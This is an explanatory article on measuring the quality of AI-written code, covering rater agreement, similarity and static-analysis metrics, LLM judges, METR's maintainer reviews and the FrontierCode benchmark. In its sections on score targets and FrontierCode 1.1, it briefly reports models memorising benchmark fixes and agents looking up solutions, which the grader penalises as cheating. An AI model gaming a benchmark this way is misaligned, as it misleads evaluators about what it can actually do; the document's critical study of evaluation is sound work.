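Measuring agreement requires at least two raters. If there are only two and they disagree, it's unclear which of them is unusual. A third rater helps with that and can break ties on yes-or-no questions.

Averaging over more raters also makes scores more stable. If the intraclass correlation for one rater is ρ, the reliability of the average of k raters is kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.5, this is 0.67 for two raters, 0.75 for three, 0.80 for four and 0.89 for eight. Three or four raters are therefore often enough for a reliable average score, unless agreement is poor.

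Conclusions about how other people would rate the code require more raters. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, notes that earlier formulas for the uncertainty of agreement accounted for the choice of items but not of raters. Rating all 615 attack patterns would have measured those four doctoral students precisely without showing how common raters like the second one are. With one strict rater out of four, the Wilson interval for the share of strict raters in general runs from 5 to 70 percent.

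All of the raters can judge a shared random sample and, if they agree well enough, divide the remaining snippets among themselves. The sample has to include enough bad code to show whether the raters agree on which code is bad.

### Resolving disagreements

Evaluators should calculate agreement from the labels that raters assigned independently, before any discussion. Raters usually agree after a discussion, but that may only mean that the others gave in to the most senior or most stubborn person.

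A majority vote is the quickest way to settle a label, but it depends on the majority being more likely to be right, which is doubtful when a fault is easy to miss. In the attack-pattern study, a majority vote overrules all of rater 2's rejections, whether or not they were justified. With four raters, the vote can also tie.

A safer rule is to review any snippet that at least one rater rejected. The rater who objected writes down the reason, and the others check whether the fault is real. If they still disagree, someone who hasn't rated the snippet decides, preferably without knowing who gave which label. This misses faults that no rater noticed and can make the final labels stricter, so the evaluator should put some unanimously accepted snippets through the same review.

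Averaging is a common way to combine raters' scores. Wang and colleagues used the average of their two raters' overall scores as the final human score. This works well for small differences, but a large gap often means that the raters understood the question differently. In that case, the instructions need fixing and the raters should score the affected snippets again.

Some disagreements have no right answer. If the specification is ambiguous or two raters prefer different styles, the evaluator can keep both ratings and report how often they differ.

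### Agreement is not accuracy

Raters can agree and all be wrong. Four people who glance at the function that was supposed to average orders over £100 might all accept it, because the names are clear and the mistake is a single character. Their agreement would be 100 percent. Correcting for chance wouldn't reveal the mistake, since it removes only the agreement expected from independent labels, and these raters all missed the mistake for the same reason.

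Raters are especially likely to make the same mistakes when they have similar training or see the same misleading comment. Even experts may not provide a fixed standard, since maintainers have rejected human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

Shankar and Bangdiwala call agreement between raters "reliability" and agreement with a trusted standard "validity". Mismatched pairs and code with deliberately inserted faults provide such a standard. If four raters all accept the same 20 of 30 faulty snippets and reject the other 10, their kappa on those snippets is 1, although they missed two-thirds of the faults.

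## Using automatic scores in place of human raters

People can rarely rate more than a few hundred snippets by hand, so researchers often use scores that a computer can produce for thousands. Some measure how closely the code resembles a reference solution. Others come from static analysis or from an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares code. These scores are useful only as far as they predict how careful raters would score the code.

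### Similarity to a reference solution

BLEU, which was built to grade machine translation, counts short runs of tokens that a candidate shares with a reference. Suppose the reference is the correct version of the function that averages orders over £100:

```python
def average_large_order(orders):
    large = [value for value in orders if value > 100]
    if not large:
        return 0
    return sum(large) / len(large)
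```

Let pₙ be the share of the candidate's runs of n tokens that also occur in the reference. A repeated run counts only as often as it appears there. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = B \times (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

where B is a penalty for candidates shorter than the reference, and is 1 for the rest. Scores are usually multiplied by 100.

This calculation uses only the second line, which has 13 tokens, to keep the arithmetic short. A candidate that uses `>=` instead of `>` is wrong, but it shares 12 of 13 single tokens, 10 of 12 pairs, 8 of 11 triples and 7 of 10 runs of four. Its BLEU score is 79. Another candidate renames `value` to `v`, which doesn't change what the code does. Every run of four tokens contains a `v`, so none match and the score is 0. Some versions of BLEU adjust the counts to avoid zeros, but the wrong candidate would still score far higher.

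Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) tried to fix this in *CodeBLEU* by averaging BLEU with three other scores. The first counts single tokens but gives keywords such as `for` five times the weight. The second compares the syntax trees, which show how the parts of the code nest, and ignores names. The third compares the data flow, meaning which variables each value comes from. With all four scores weighted equally, the two candidates score as follows.

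| Part | `>=` instead of `>` (wrong) | `v` instead of `value` (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 79 | 0 |
| Weighted tokens | 96 | 88 |
| Syntax tree | 100 | 100 |
| Data flow | 100 | 100 |
| CodeBLEU | 94 | 72 |

CodeBLEU narrows the gap, but the wrong line still scores higher, because changing an operator affects neither the structure of the code nor where its values come from.

CodeBLEU does better on other faults. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a function that should return an average returns a different variable. It scores 95.47 on BLEU and its syntax tree matches perfectly, but the data flow differs. In another pair of examples, a function with a missing bracket and three other faults scores 75.43 on BLEU, almost the same as the 75.71 for a correct function with a renamed variable. Their CodeBLEU scores are further apart, at 69.73 and 88.04, though 69.73 is still high for code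 that can't compile.

Researchers relied on BLEU for years without checking that it matched human opinion of code. Evtikhiev and colleagues listed 13 code generation papers from 2016 to 2022, ten of which reported BLEU. Some recent papers had declared one model better than another because of tiny differences in such scores. Evtikhiev and colleagues compared six similarity metrics, including CodeBLEU, with ratings by developers. They had only a few real models, so they made artificial ones by replacing some of a model's answers with ones that people had rated higher or lower.

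On the one-line Python answers, a difference of less than 5 points on any metric was too small to show which model was better with 95 percent confidence. On the Hearthstone cards, where all the programs have nearly the same structure, 2 points were enough. ChrF, a simple metric that compares runs of characters, did better than BLEU and CodeBLEU.

Later results were no better. In Wang and colleagues' study of 450 responses, BLEU correlated with human scores at 0.56 for newly written code and 0.28 for translated code. Similarity metrics also need a reference solution, which many entries in the attack-pattern study lack. Comparing embeddings, as that study did to check consistency, also leaves open whether similar code is equally good.

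### Complexity, maintainability and code smells

Static analysis needs no reference and works on code that can't be run. Its best-known measure, cyclomatic complexity, is the number of decision points in a function plus one. The function above has a complexity of 4 because it has three decision points: the loop inside the square brackets, the condition `value > 100`, and the check for an empty list. The version with `>=` also scores 4, since complexity measures how many paths the code has, not whether they are correct.

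The maintainability index combines complexity with length. Radon, a tool for Python, calculates it as

$$\frac{100}{171}\left(171 - 5.2\ln V - 0.23G - 16.2\ln L + 50\sin\sqrt{2.4C}\right)$$

and keeps the result between 0 and 100. L is the number of lines of code and G is the cyclomatic complexity. V is the Halstead volume, which grows with the number and variety of operators and values. C is the percentage of comment lines, converted from degrees to radians.

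With these weights, doubling both L and V lowers the score by about 9 points, while an extra decision lowers it by only 0.13. Adding comments equal to a fifth of the code lines raises the score by about 23 points, even if the comments are useless.

Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, applied Radon, SonarQube and the style checker Pylint to 65,663 Python programs. Seventy-three models, none of them recent, wrote the programs for problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest tasks. The table shows averages for four models on hard problems, counting only programs that passed the tests.

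| Model | Complexity | Maintainability index | Pylint findings per program | Findings per 100 lines | Comments per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.1 | 76 | 12.4 | 45 | 23 |
| o3 | 13.5 | 61 | 9.7 | 27 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.5 | 41 | 13.4 | 32 | 0.1 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 18.1 | 40 | 59.4 | 127 | 0 |

The models write in different styles, and which one is best depends on the metric. Claude Opus 4 has the highest maintainability index, but o3 has fewer Pylint findings. By Radon's formula, comments alone could account for roughly 24 of the 35 points separating Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 on the maintainability index. The models also solved different sets of hard problems, so a weak model's average may cover only the easier ones.

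Program length also affects the number of Pylint findings. Among correct programs by Qwen3-235B, findings per program rose from 5.2 on easy problems to 13.9 on hard ones, mainly because the programs for hard problems were longer. Findings per 100 lines fell from 46 to 34. Across all the models, programs that passed their tests tended to be longer than those that failed, so rewarding short, simple code could favour unfinished answers. Huang and colleagues therefore report each measure separately and advise against treating any of them as definitive of quality.

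A code smell is a feature of code that suggests trouble later, such as a duplicated block, an unexplained number or a class that does too much. Paul and colleagues counted smells in language models' Java solutions to 1,000 tasks, half from textbooks and half from Stack Overflow, and compared the counts with those for human-written solutions.

| Author of the code | Smells per solution | Increase over human code |
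|---|---|---|
| Humans | 19.4 | |
| Falcon-7B | 27.6 | 42% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 31.4 | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.8 | 64% |
| Codex | 35.8 | 85% |

These models date from 2021 to 2023, so the percentages don't describe current models. The study also doesn't adjust the counts for length, and many of the rules concern indentation or documentation, which a short textbook answer may reasonably neglect. The results by topic, which show the largest increases on object-oriented topics and a decrease on regular expressions, are doubtful. The study reports that human-written solutions average between 2 and 7 smells on every topic but 19.4 overall, which is impossible.

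People don't always accept what static analysis tools report. Paul and colleagues cite a study of five coding assistants in which two reviewers examined a sample of the issues these tools had found. Both reviewers confirmed only 62.7 percent of the sampled issues.

Automatic scores can also fail to distinguish between programs. SonarQube gave all nine DNA programs tested by Szych and Schwerk an A in every category, whatever their test results. By default, it gives an A for maintainability if fixing the code smells would take no more than 5 percent of the estimated time to write the program, and none of the nine exceeded 1.1 percent.

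The underlying smell counts ranged from 1 to 11, but they didn't match the developers' opinions. Six of the ten developers preferred the Claude program, even though it had more smells than either of the two programs they compared it with.

### How language models judge code

An LLM judge can read the specification, so it can in principle assess relevance as well as style. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, found 42 studies of such judges in software engineering, 27 of which covered generated code. A judge can score one answer at a time, choose between two or rank several. The prompt sets the criteria and may include a reference solution.

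Rubric grading divides the decision into smaller ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement*, Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin (2025) had a model list the functions a task required, describe what the code did, and compare the two in both directions. They tested this on 150 tasks in Bash, a command-line language, and ran the code to find out which answers were right. The method was up to 8 percent more accurate than a judge that only gave a score. A rubric can also give its items different weights, as Cognition's FrontierCode does.

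A person can also find the judge's mistakes more easily from its list than from a bare score of 3, and can add any requirement the list omits.

### Agreement with human scores

Wang and colleagues compared the scores of several judges with the average overall score from their two human raters. The judges saw the instruction and the response, but not the reference answer that the humans had. The table gives the correlations.

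| Compared scores | Translated code | Newly written code | Summaries of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human with the other | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o with the human average | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 with the human average | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| ChrF++ (similarity) with the human average | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

For translated code, GPT-4o agreed with the human scores almost as closely as the two raters agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favours the judges because the average of two raters' scores is steadier than either rater's scores alone. For newly written code, the best judge was hardly better than ChrF++, and for summaries both judges were much worse. More elaborate methods, such as averaging 20 scores from GPT-4o, raised its correlations by at most 0.06.

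Choosing between two answers was harder. The judge could pick either answer or declare a tie, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The best method was right 65 percent of the time for translations and 55 percent for new code.

### Agreement with test results

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of LLM judges with test results instead of human ratings. Eight models judged 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, some written by humans and some by the models themselves. The researchers first removed 59 benchmark problems whose reference solution failed and 27 whose tests accepted a function that did nothing useful.

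GPT-4-turbo was the best judge. It accepted 72 percent of the correct Java methods but also 50 percent of the wrong ones. It was stricter in Python, accepting 46 percent of the correct functions and 35 percent of the wrong ones. Its agreement with the test results, measured by kappa, was 0.21 in Java and 0.10 in Python. The smallest model, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, accepted 82 percent of the correct Java methods and 79 percent of the wrong ones, so its verdicts barely separated correct methods from wrong ones.

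GPT-4-turbo's error rates in judging Java make large differences in quality look much smaller. It accepts 72 percent of correct methods and 50 percent of incorrect ones. If 80 percent of a model's methods were correct, GPT-4-turbo would accept 0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 50, or about 68 percent. If only 20 percent were correct, it would still accept about 54 percent.

### The AXIOM benchmark

Many collections of generated code contain few bad programs, which makes it hard to test whether a judge notices them. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by deliberately damaging working programs. Several of these researchers had also worked on the study of 450 responses.

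The AXIOM benchmark has 1,962 programs in C++, Java and Python, each scored from 0 to 5 by how much repair it needs. A program scored 5 is ready to use. One scored 4 works but needs small improvements in quality, and one scored 3 also works but needs large ones. A score of 2 means a functional fault needs a small repair, 1 means it needs a large one, and 0 means the program should be rewritten. Language models altered programs according to 45 rules, such as replacing clear names with single letters or removing an input check. Tests showed whether each program still worked, and an experienced programmer reviewed every score.

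The judges were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each used with three methods. On the 1,632 programs worth repairing, their scores had rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.49 with the true scores, compared with 0.11 for CodeBLEU. They were much worse at giving the right score. Krippendorff's alpha, which falls when scores are consistently too high or low, ranged from −0.09 to 0.32. The judges' average scores ranged from 1.39 to 2.36, while the true average was 2.94, so a rule such as "accept anything above 3" would reject a lot of good code.

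The judges were also better at detecting faults than at judging style. The Matthews correlation is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect yes-or-no answers. By this measure, a judge using a single prompt scored 0.35 to 0.40 on whether a program worked. The judges scored only 0.05 to 0.15 on whether working code was also of high quality, while similarity metrics scored 0.25 to 0.33. The higher scores don't show that similarity metrics measure quality, because the poor programs were edited copies of good ones, and a program that differed more from the reference had often been damaged more.

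To test consistency, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash score part of the AXIOM benchmark five times. Alpha between the runs was 0.87 with a single prompt, but only 0.52 when the judge planned its work, used tools and discussed the result with other judges, because each step added some variation. Although the single prompt gave more consistent scores, their average alpha with the true scores was only 0.17, so it mostly repeated the same mistakes.

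All of these judges are old, and newer ones are probably better. For example, GPT-5.2 was much better than GPT-4 at describing the altered programs in the study by Khatib and colleagues. Describing programs is related to judging code, but this result doesn't replace testing a current judge on the code in question.

### Known biases

LLM judges can be too harsh, as in AXIOM, or too lenient, as GPT-4-turbo was with wrong Java methods. Which way they err depends on the model, the prompt and the code.

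Automatic scores can also reward length. In one case from Wang and colleagues, a model was asked to summarise a function briefly but explained it step by step. The human raters gave the summary 2.75 out of 5, but GPT-4o gave it 5 and praised its completeness. Long comments in generated code could have the same effect, so evaluators should compare scores with and without them.

When a judge compares two answers, their order may affect its choice. Wang and colleagues report that the methods based on large models gave the same verdict on new code only 13 to 24 percent of the time when the answers were swapped, but some of their figures contradict each other. If a verdict changes with the order, at most one of the two verdicts can be right. A judge that was consistent on 17 percent of translation pairs could therefore be right at most 59 percent of the time, yet the study gives one such judge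 an accuracy of 65 percent. The consistency figures may instead count how often the judge chose the same position, first or second, in which case lower would be better.

Evaluators can easily measure the effect of order by requesting each comparison in both orders. If the verdicts differ, evaluators can record a tie or ask a person to judge the pair.

A judge model may also give higher scores to code written by itself or a related model. Using a judge from another company reduces this risk, but that judge may still give higher scores to code in a style similar to its own. The evaluator can check for this bias by comparing the judge's scores with human ratings of the same code to see whether the judge overrates one model's code.

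### Correcting a judge's total

A biased judge can still be useful if people measure its errors. The evaluator first fixes the judge's model and prompt, then runs it on all the code. Next, raters label a random subset without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the evaluator uses those labels to improve the prompt, they need a fresh subset to measure the errors.

Suppose a judge checks all 615 snippets in a set like the attack-pattern study's and accepts 523 as relevant, or 85 percent. Raters then label 100 of the 615, with these results:

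| | Raters say relevant | Raters say not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 74 | 12 | 86 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 10 | 14 |

Of the snippets the judge accepted, 74 out of 86 were relevant. Applying that share to all 523 accepted snippets gives about 450 relevant ones. Of the snippets it rejected, 4 out of 14 were relevant, which gives about 26 of the remaining 92. The corrected total is 476 out of 615, or 77 percent instead of the judge's 85 percent.

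The margin of error is about 7 points, compared with about 8 for the 100 hand ratings alone, so this judge added very little. If it had made only 4 mistakes in the 100 instead of 16, the margin would have been about 4 points, which would take about 400 ratings to achieve by hand. The calculation also treats the raters as correct, so any faults they missed will still affect the corrected total.

The simplest way to correct the judge's scores is to add the average difference between the raters' scores and the judge's. If raters score the subset 0.6 points higher than the judge on average, the evaluator adds 0.6 to the judge's average for the whole set. This corrects the average but not any errors in how the judge ranks the snippets.

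The evaluator has to measure the correction again when the model under test changes. Suppose the same judge, with the same error rates, checks code from a new model that is relevant only half the time. It would accept about 75 percent of the snippets, and the old correction would adjust that to 72 percent, far above the true 50. The old correction treats 86 percent of accepted snippets as relevant, but for the new model the share is only about 63 percent. A new hand-rated sample would reveal the difference. The evaluator also needs a new sample when the judge changes, for example because its developer has retired the old version.

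## Why no single number has been accepted

Compile rates, test results, relevance ratings and readability scores can all describe the same code, but people choosing a model usually want one figure. Critics of a single score raise four objections, which aren't equally strong: the measures assess different qualities, they give conflicting results for the same code, their weights depend on the use, and any score loses meaning once developers optimise for it.

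### Different questions

Measures of different things can still be combined. A consumer price index can cover bread, rent and train tickets because their prices are all in money and statisticians can weight them by what households spend. Measures of code quality have no common unit, and nobody can say in general how many points of readability make up for a failed test.

A single number would still be enough if the measures nearly always ranked code the same way, because people could then use the easiest one to apply. The objection to a single number therefore depends on how often the measures disagree.

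### Maintainers' decisions on code that passed its tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a direct comparison in March 2026. It asked four maintainers, who have authority to accept changes into a project, to review changes that coding agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one on Sphinx, which builds documentation, and one on pytest, which runs tests. They reviewed 296 AI changes, plus 47 human changes that the projects had merged. The AI changes covered 95 issues and came from five models, the oldest an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

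The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, much as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each one. They either accepted the change or requested revisions and gave their main reason. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. In the main analysis, METR counted any change that failed the benchmark's own tests as rejected, without a review.

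Merge rates were 35 percentage points below test scores on average. But the maintainers accepted only about 68 percent of the 47 human changes, so they presumably would have rejected some good AI changes too. METR therefore divided each merge rate by 68 percent. For example, a model with a merge rate of 34 percent gets an adjusted rate of 50 percent. After this adjustment, the gap was about 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

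The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68 percent, which is large with only 47 changes. The Wilson interval runs from about 54 to 80 percent. Based on METR's two gaps, the adjusted gap would be about 15 points at the low end of that interval and 29 at the high end, compared with 24, so a gap remains across the whole interval.

Some rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the issue. The mix of reasons for rejection differed between models with similar test results. GPT-5 had 61 passing changes and Claude Opus 4 had 60, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'. The share of acceptable changes hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many more of the failures were due only to poor quality.

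METR also estimated how long a task can take a person before a model's chance of completing it falls to 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 50 minutes when success was judged by tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers. For GPT-5, it was 39 minutes and 2 minutes. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most tasks in the benchmark take people a similar amount of time, but a difference this large is hard to explain by noise.

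Merge rates also seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, though METR treats this as weak evidence. When it included only models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The study has other limits, most of which METR points out. Each agent had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, couldn't respond to the review. Better prompting might fix many of the quality problems, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. All the runs used one benchmark and one harness. The maintainers didn't have the automatic checks that normally run on a new change, the issues were old, and some reviewers may have recognised the human changes. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

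If the tests reject good code, counting every failed test as a rejection also makes the gap look larger. Maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one. METR got similar results after correcting for that error rate. But METR hadn't picked those changes at random, and later audits of SWE-bench Verified found many more over-strict tests. A higher error rate would narrow the gap further.

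### Useful code that fails its tests

An older study, *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2023), found disagreement in the other direction. The researchers recruited 49 professional programmers and analysed the answers of 46. Each programmer saw up to 12 HumanEval problems, each with a reference solution and a program generated by one of five early models. The programmers rated, from 1 to 5, whether the two programs were equivalent, how useful the generated one would be as a starting point, and how much work it would take to fix.

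All but two of the 77 programs that passed their tests scored at least 3 for usefulness, but so did 90 of the 213 that failed (42 percent). For example, a function for counting even and odd digits failed its tests but needed only a call to remove the minus sign from negative numbers. Usefulness correlated at 0.94 with how little work the programmers expected and at 0.87 with how accurate they thought the code was.

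Dibia and colleagues then combined test results with edit similarity, which is 1 minus the number of single-character edits that separate the program from the reference, divided by the length of the longer text. Their combined score is

$$\min(1,\ \text{pass} + \text{edit similarity})$$

where "pass" is 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 if it doesn't. A program that passes gets full marks however it is written, and one that fails gets credit for being close to a known solution. This score had a correlation of 0.70 with usefulness, compared with about 0.61 for test results alone and 0.48 for edit similarity alone.

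The improvement is encouraging but uncertain, because the researchers designed the formula after looking at the same data they tested it on. They also chose many problems on which tests and similarity disagreed, so 42 percent isn't an estimate for generated code in general. The programmers were imagining a suggestion in their editor, which they could ignore or correct, and they could see a correct solution beside it.

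Whether a score is suitable depends on how the code will be used. The function that should average orders over £100 but includes those of exactly £100 differs from the correct version by one character in about 158. It fails a proper test but still has a combined score of 0.99. That score is fair for a suggestion that a programmer will check, but dangerous for code that a company will use in its accounts unchecked.

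### Weights depend on the use

Suppose model A passes 80 percent of tests and averages 3.0 for readability on a scale from 1 to 5, while model B passes 70 percent and averages 4.5. To combine the two measures, an evaluator can rescale readability to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. A then scores 0.5 for readability and B scores 0.875.

| Weight of tests | Weight of readability | Model A | Model B |
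|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

A wins if tests get more than about 79 percent of the weight, and B wins otherwise. A team that will run the code and never edit it might reasonably choose the first row, and a teacher might reasonably choose the second. Further measurement of the two models could not settle which choice is right.

Even equal weights favour one measure over the other. The models differ by 0.1 on tests and by 0.375 on readability, so readability decides the result. The way the evaluator rescales the ratings can also change which model wins. Dividing the readability ratings by 5 instead gives A 0.6 and B 0.9, and A then wins whenever tests have more than 75 percent of the weight. With 77 percent of the weight on tests, A wins under this method but B wins under the original one.

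A model that is better on every measure ranks first with any weights. The choice of weights is a problem only when the measures disagree, as both METR and Dibia and colleagues found they do.

### When the score becomes a target

According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the benchmark had become a standard figure in announcements of leading models, and OpenAI used progress of this kind to track risks from its own models. These uses give developers an incentive to raise the score by any means. Models had also memorised some of the fixes, so a higher score didn't necessarily mean better programming.

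This is an argument against relying on any published target, though, not just a single number, because a developer can optimise for four scores as well as for one. It helps to add a measure that nobody has trained for, such as METR's reviews by maintainers.

A weighted average has its own weakness, because a developer can raise it by improving whichever part is easiest. With equal weights, raising model A's readability from 3.0 to 4.0 adds 0.125 to its total, as much as raising its test pass rate by 25 percentage points. If raters like comments, a developer could get most of that gain by training the model to write more comments, without fixing any faults.

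### Averaging and gating

Gating prevents this kind of trade. The evaluator marks some requirements as essential, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero, whatever its other qualities.

For example, the function that lists lapsed customers but ignores the marketing opt-outs meets three of its four requirements, so it scores 0.75 on an equally weighted average. It scores 0 if respecting the opt-outs is treated as essential, which is the better score for a company that might be fined for emailing customers who opted out.

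However, a gated score, like pass@k, doesn't show how close a failed solution came to passing. The average would be more useful for tracking whether a model is improving, and the gated score for deciding whether to release the code.

Gating also becomes much stricter as the number of essential requirements grows. A model that meets each requirement 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, will meet all of them 60 percent of the time if there are ten and 49 percent of the time if there are 14. Adding four requirements could therefore lower the same model's score by 11 points.

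Grading mistakes add up in the same way. If each check wrongly rejects 2 percent of sound solutions, using ten checks as gates gives a zero to about 18 percent of perfect solutions. Averaging the same ten checks would lower a perfect solution's expected score by only 2 percent. An evaluator should therefore have few gates and check them more carefully than anything else in the rubric.

### The case for one number

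A company buying a coding agent has to pick one, and a developer with two versions of a model has to choose which to release. Both choices involve weighing the measures against each other, even if only implicitly. Nobody can criticise the weights or apply them consistently unless they are written down. Training also needs a single reward for each program, so somebody must decide how much a passed test is worth compared with readable code.

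Dibia and colleagues accept part of this argument. They recommend using a combined score to choose which model to deploy, and separate scores to find a model's faults during development.

The merge decision is a more ambitious candidate for a single number. Before accepting or rejecting a change, a maintainer considers whether it works, breaks anything, fits the project and can be maintained by others. The maintainer already weighs these factors against each other, so evaluators don't have to invent weights, and the decision has real consequences for the project.

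METR's results support this argument but also show its weakness. The maintainers caught problems that tests had missed, but they also rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference could come from the project or the reviewer. Either way, maintainers' decisions vary, and a merge rate averages over that variation.

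### FrontierCode

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn the decision whether to merge code into a repeatable score. It comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. For the first version, released on June 8, 2026, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, 36 in all, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria, which cover whether the change solves the problem, leaves the rest of the project working, passes the project's build and style checks, includes meaningful tests, touches only what it needs to, and follows good design. Each criterion is either a blocker, which a change must meet for a maintainer to merge it, or a weighted extra. Only solutions that pass every blocker earn credit, equal to the weighted share of the criteria they meet.

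Some of the checks are new. The grader evaluates an agent's own tests by running them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A scope check limits which files an agent may change and how much it may change them. When a correct solution uses different function names from the reference, a language model adapts the tests to it, which avoids one of the most common faults in older benchmarks.

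Lu and colleagues also had each author test their own criteria for flaws. The author tried to get a passing score with deliberately bad code, then wrote a valid solution unlike the reference to see whether it would fail. The author also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separated them.

The full set, called Extended, has 150 tasks. Main contains the hardest 100 of these, and Diamond the hardest 50. The table gives the first results for the best model and the best open model.

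| Model | Diamond | Main | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8% | 16% | 37% |

Because the sets overlap, we can calculate scores for the tasks each larger set adds. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 87 percent on the easiest 50 tasks, 55 percent on the middle 50 and 13 percent on the hardest 50. Kimi K2.6 scored about 79, 28 and 4 percent. The two models are therefore fairly close on easy tasks and far apart on harder ones, which no single published score shows.

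In practice, the score mostly reflects how often a model clears every blocker. Cognition (2026) reported on June 30 that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53.8 percent on Extended and cleared every blocker on 57.6 percent of attempts. If both figures come from the same runs, solutions that cleared the blockers earned about 93 percent of the available points on average. Large changes to the weights of the extras could therefore have little effect on the total, and the choice of blockers matters far more than those weights.

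### Versions 1.1 and 2.0

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes how that version dealt with cheating. The grader distinguishes ordinary internet use from looking up a solution, and gives zero to runs flagged for looking one up.

Version 2.0 followed on October 27, 2026. Cognition took its tasks from 55 percent more projects and included 43 percent more blockers. The reference solutions change 89 percent more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, the agent should fix both. The table shows the scores Cognition published with the release, using each model's best reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers.

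| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

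The same models all scored lower on version 2.0 than on version 1.1, partly because a solution now has to get past more blockers. The gap between the best and worst of these models also widened, from 11 points to 28. The new version is more useful for telling models apart, but a score such as 46 percent can't be interpreted without the version number.

### Objections to FrontierCode

Lu and colleagues keep the tasks private so that the solutions don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from auditing the blockers the way they audited SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI lists FrontierCode results, but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard instead of running the benchmark itself.

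Outside checks would be especially valuable here because FrontierCode deliberately grades requirements that the prompt doesn't state. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it counted unstated requirements as faults. Cognition argues that a good contributor would infer FrontierCode's from the instructions and the existing code. That is a reasonable distinction, but whether a good contributor would infer a particular requirement is a matter of opinion, and only Cognition and its contributors can examine the requirements.

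The one task that Lu and colleagues discuss in detail shows how fine the line can be. The agent had to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ project. For warnings of several lines, the maintainer wanted one call to cover the whole message. This is a simplified version:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may reject the file.\n";
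```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line only, and sent the rest straight to the error output:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other tools may reject the file.\n";
```

Both print the same text, but if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the second version will split the message between two places. The maintainer has a good reason to object, but another maintainer might merge the change and fix that line afterwards, or ask the agent to fix it. Because the criterion is a blocker, the solution gets zero, the same as one that doesn't compile.

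The grading also relies on language models to judge quality and adapt tests. LLM judges make enough mistakes that their verdicts need checking against people's, and a solution loses its whole score if the judge wrongly fails it on a blocker. Lu and colleagues describe many rounds of review but don't report how often the judge's verdicts match a maintainer's.

FrontierCode's developers claim a large reduction in errors but describe it in two ways. In one place, they say its rate of accepting wrong solutions is 81 percent lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. In another, they say it makes 81 percent fewer errors of both kinds than "other leading benchmarks". A benchmark could easily meet one description and not the other. The comparison also predates the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro.

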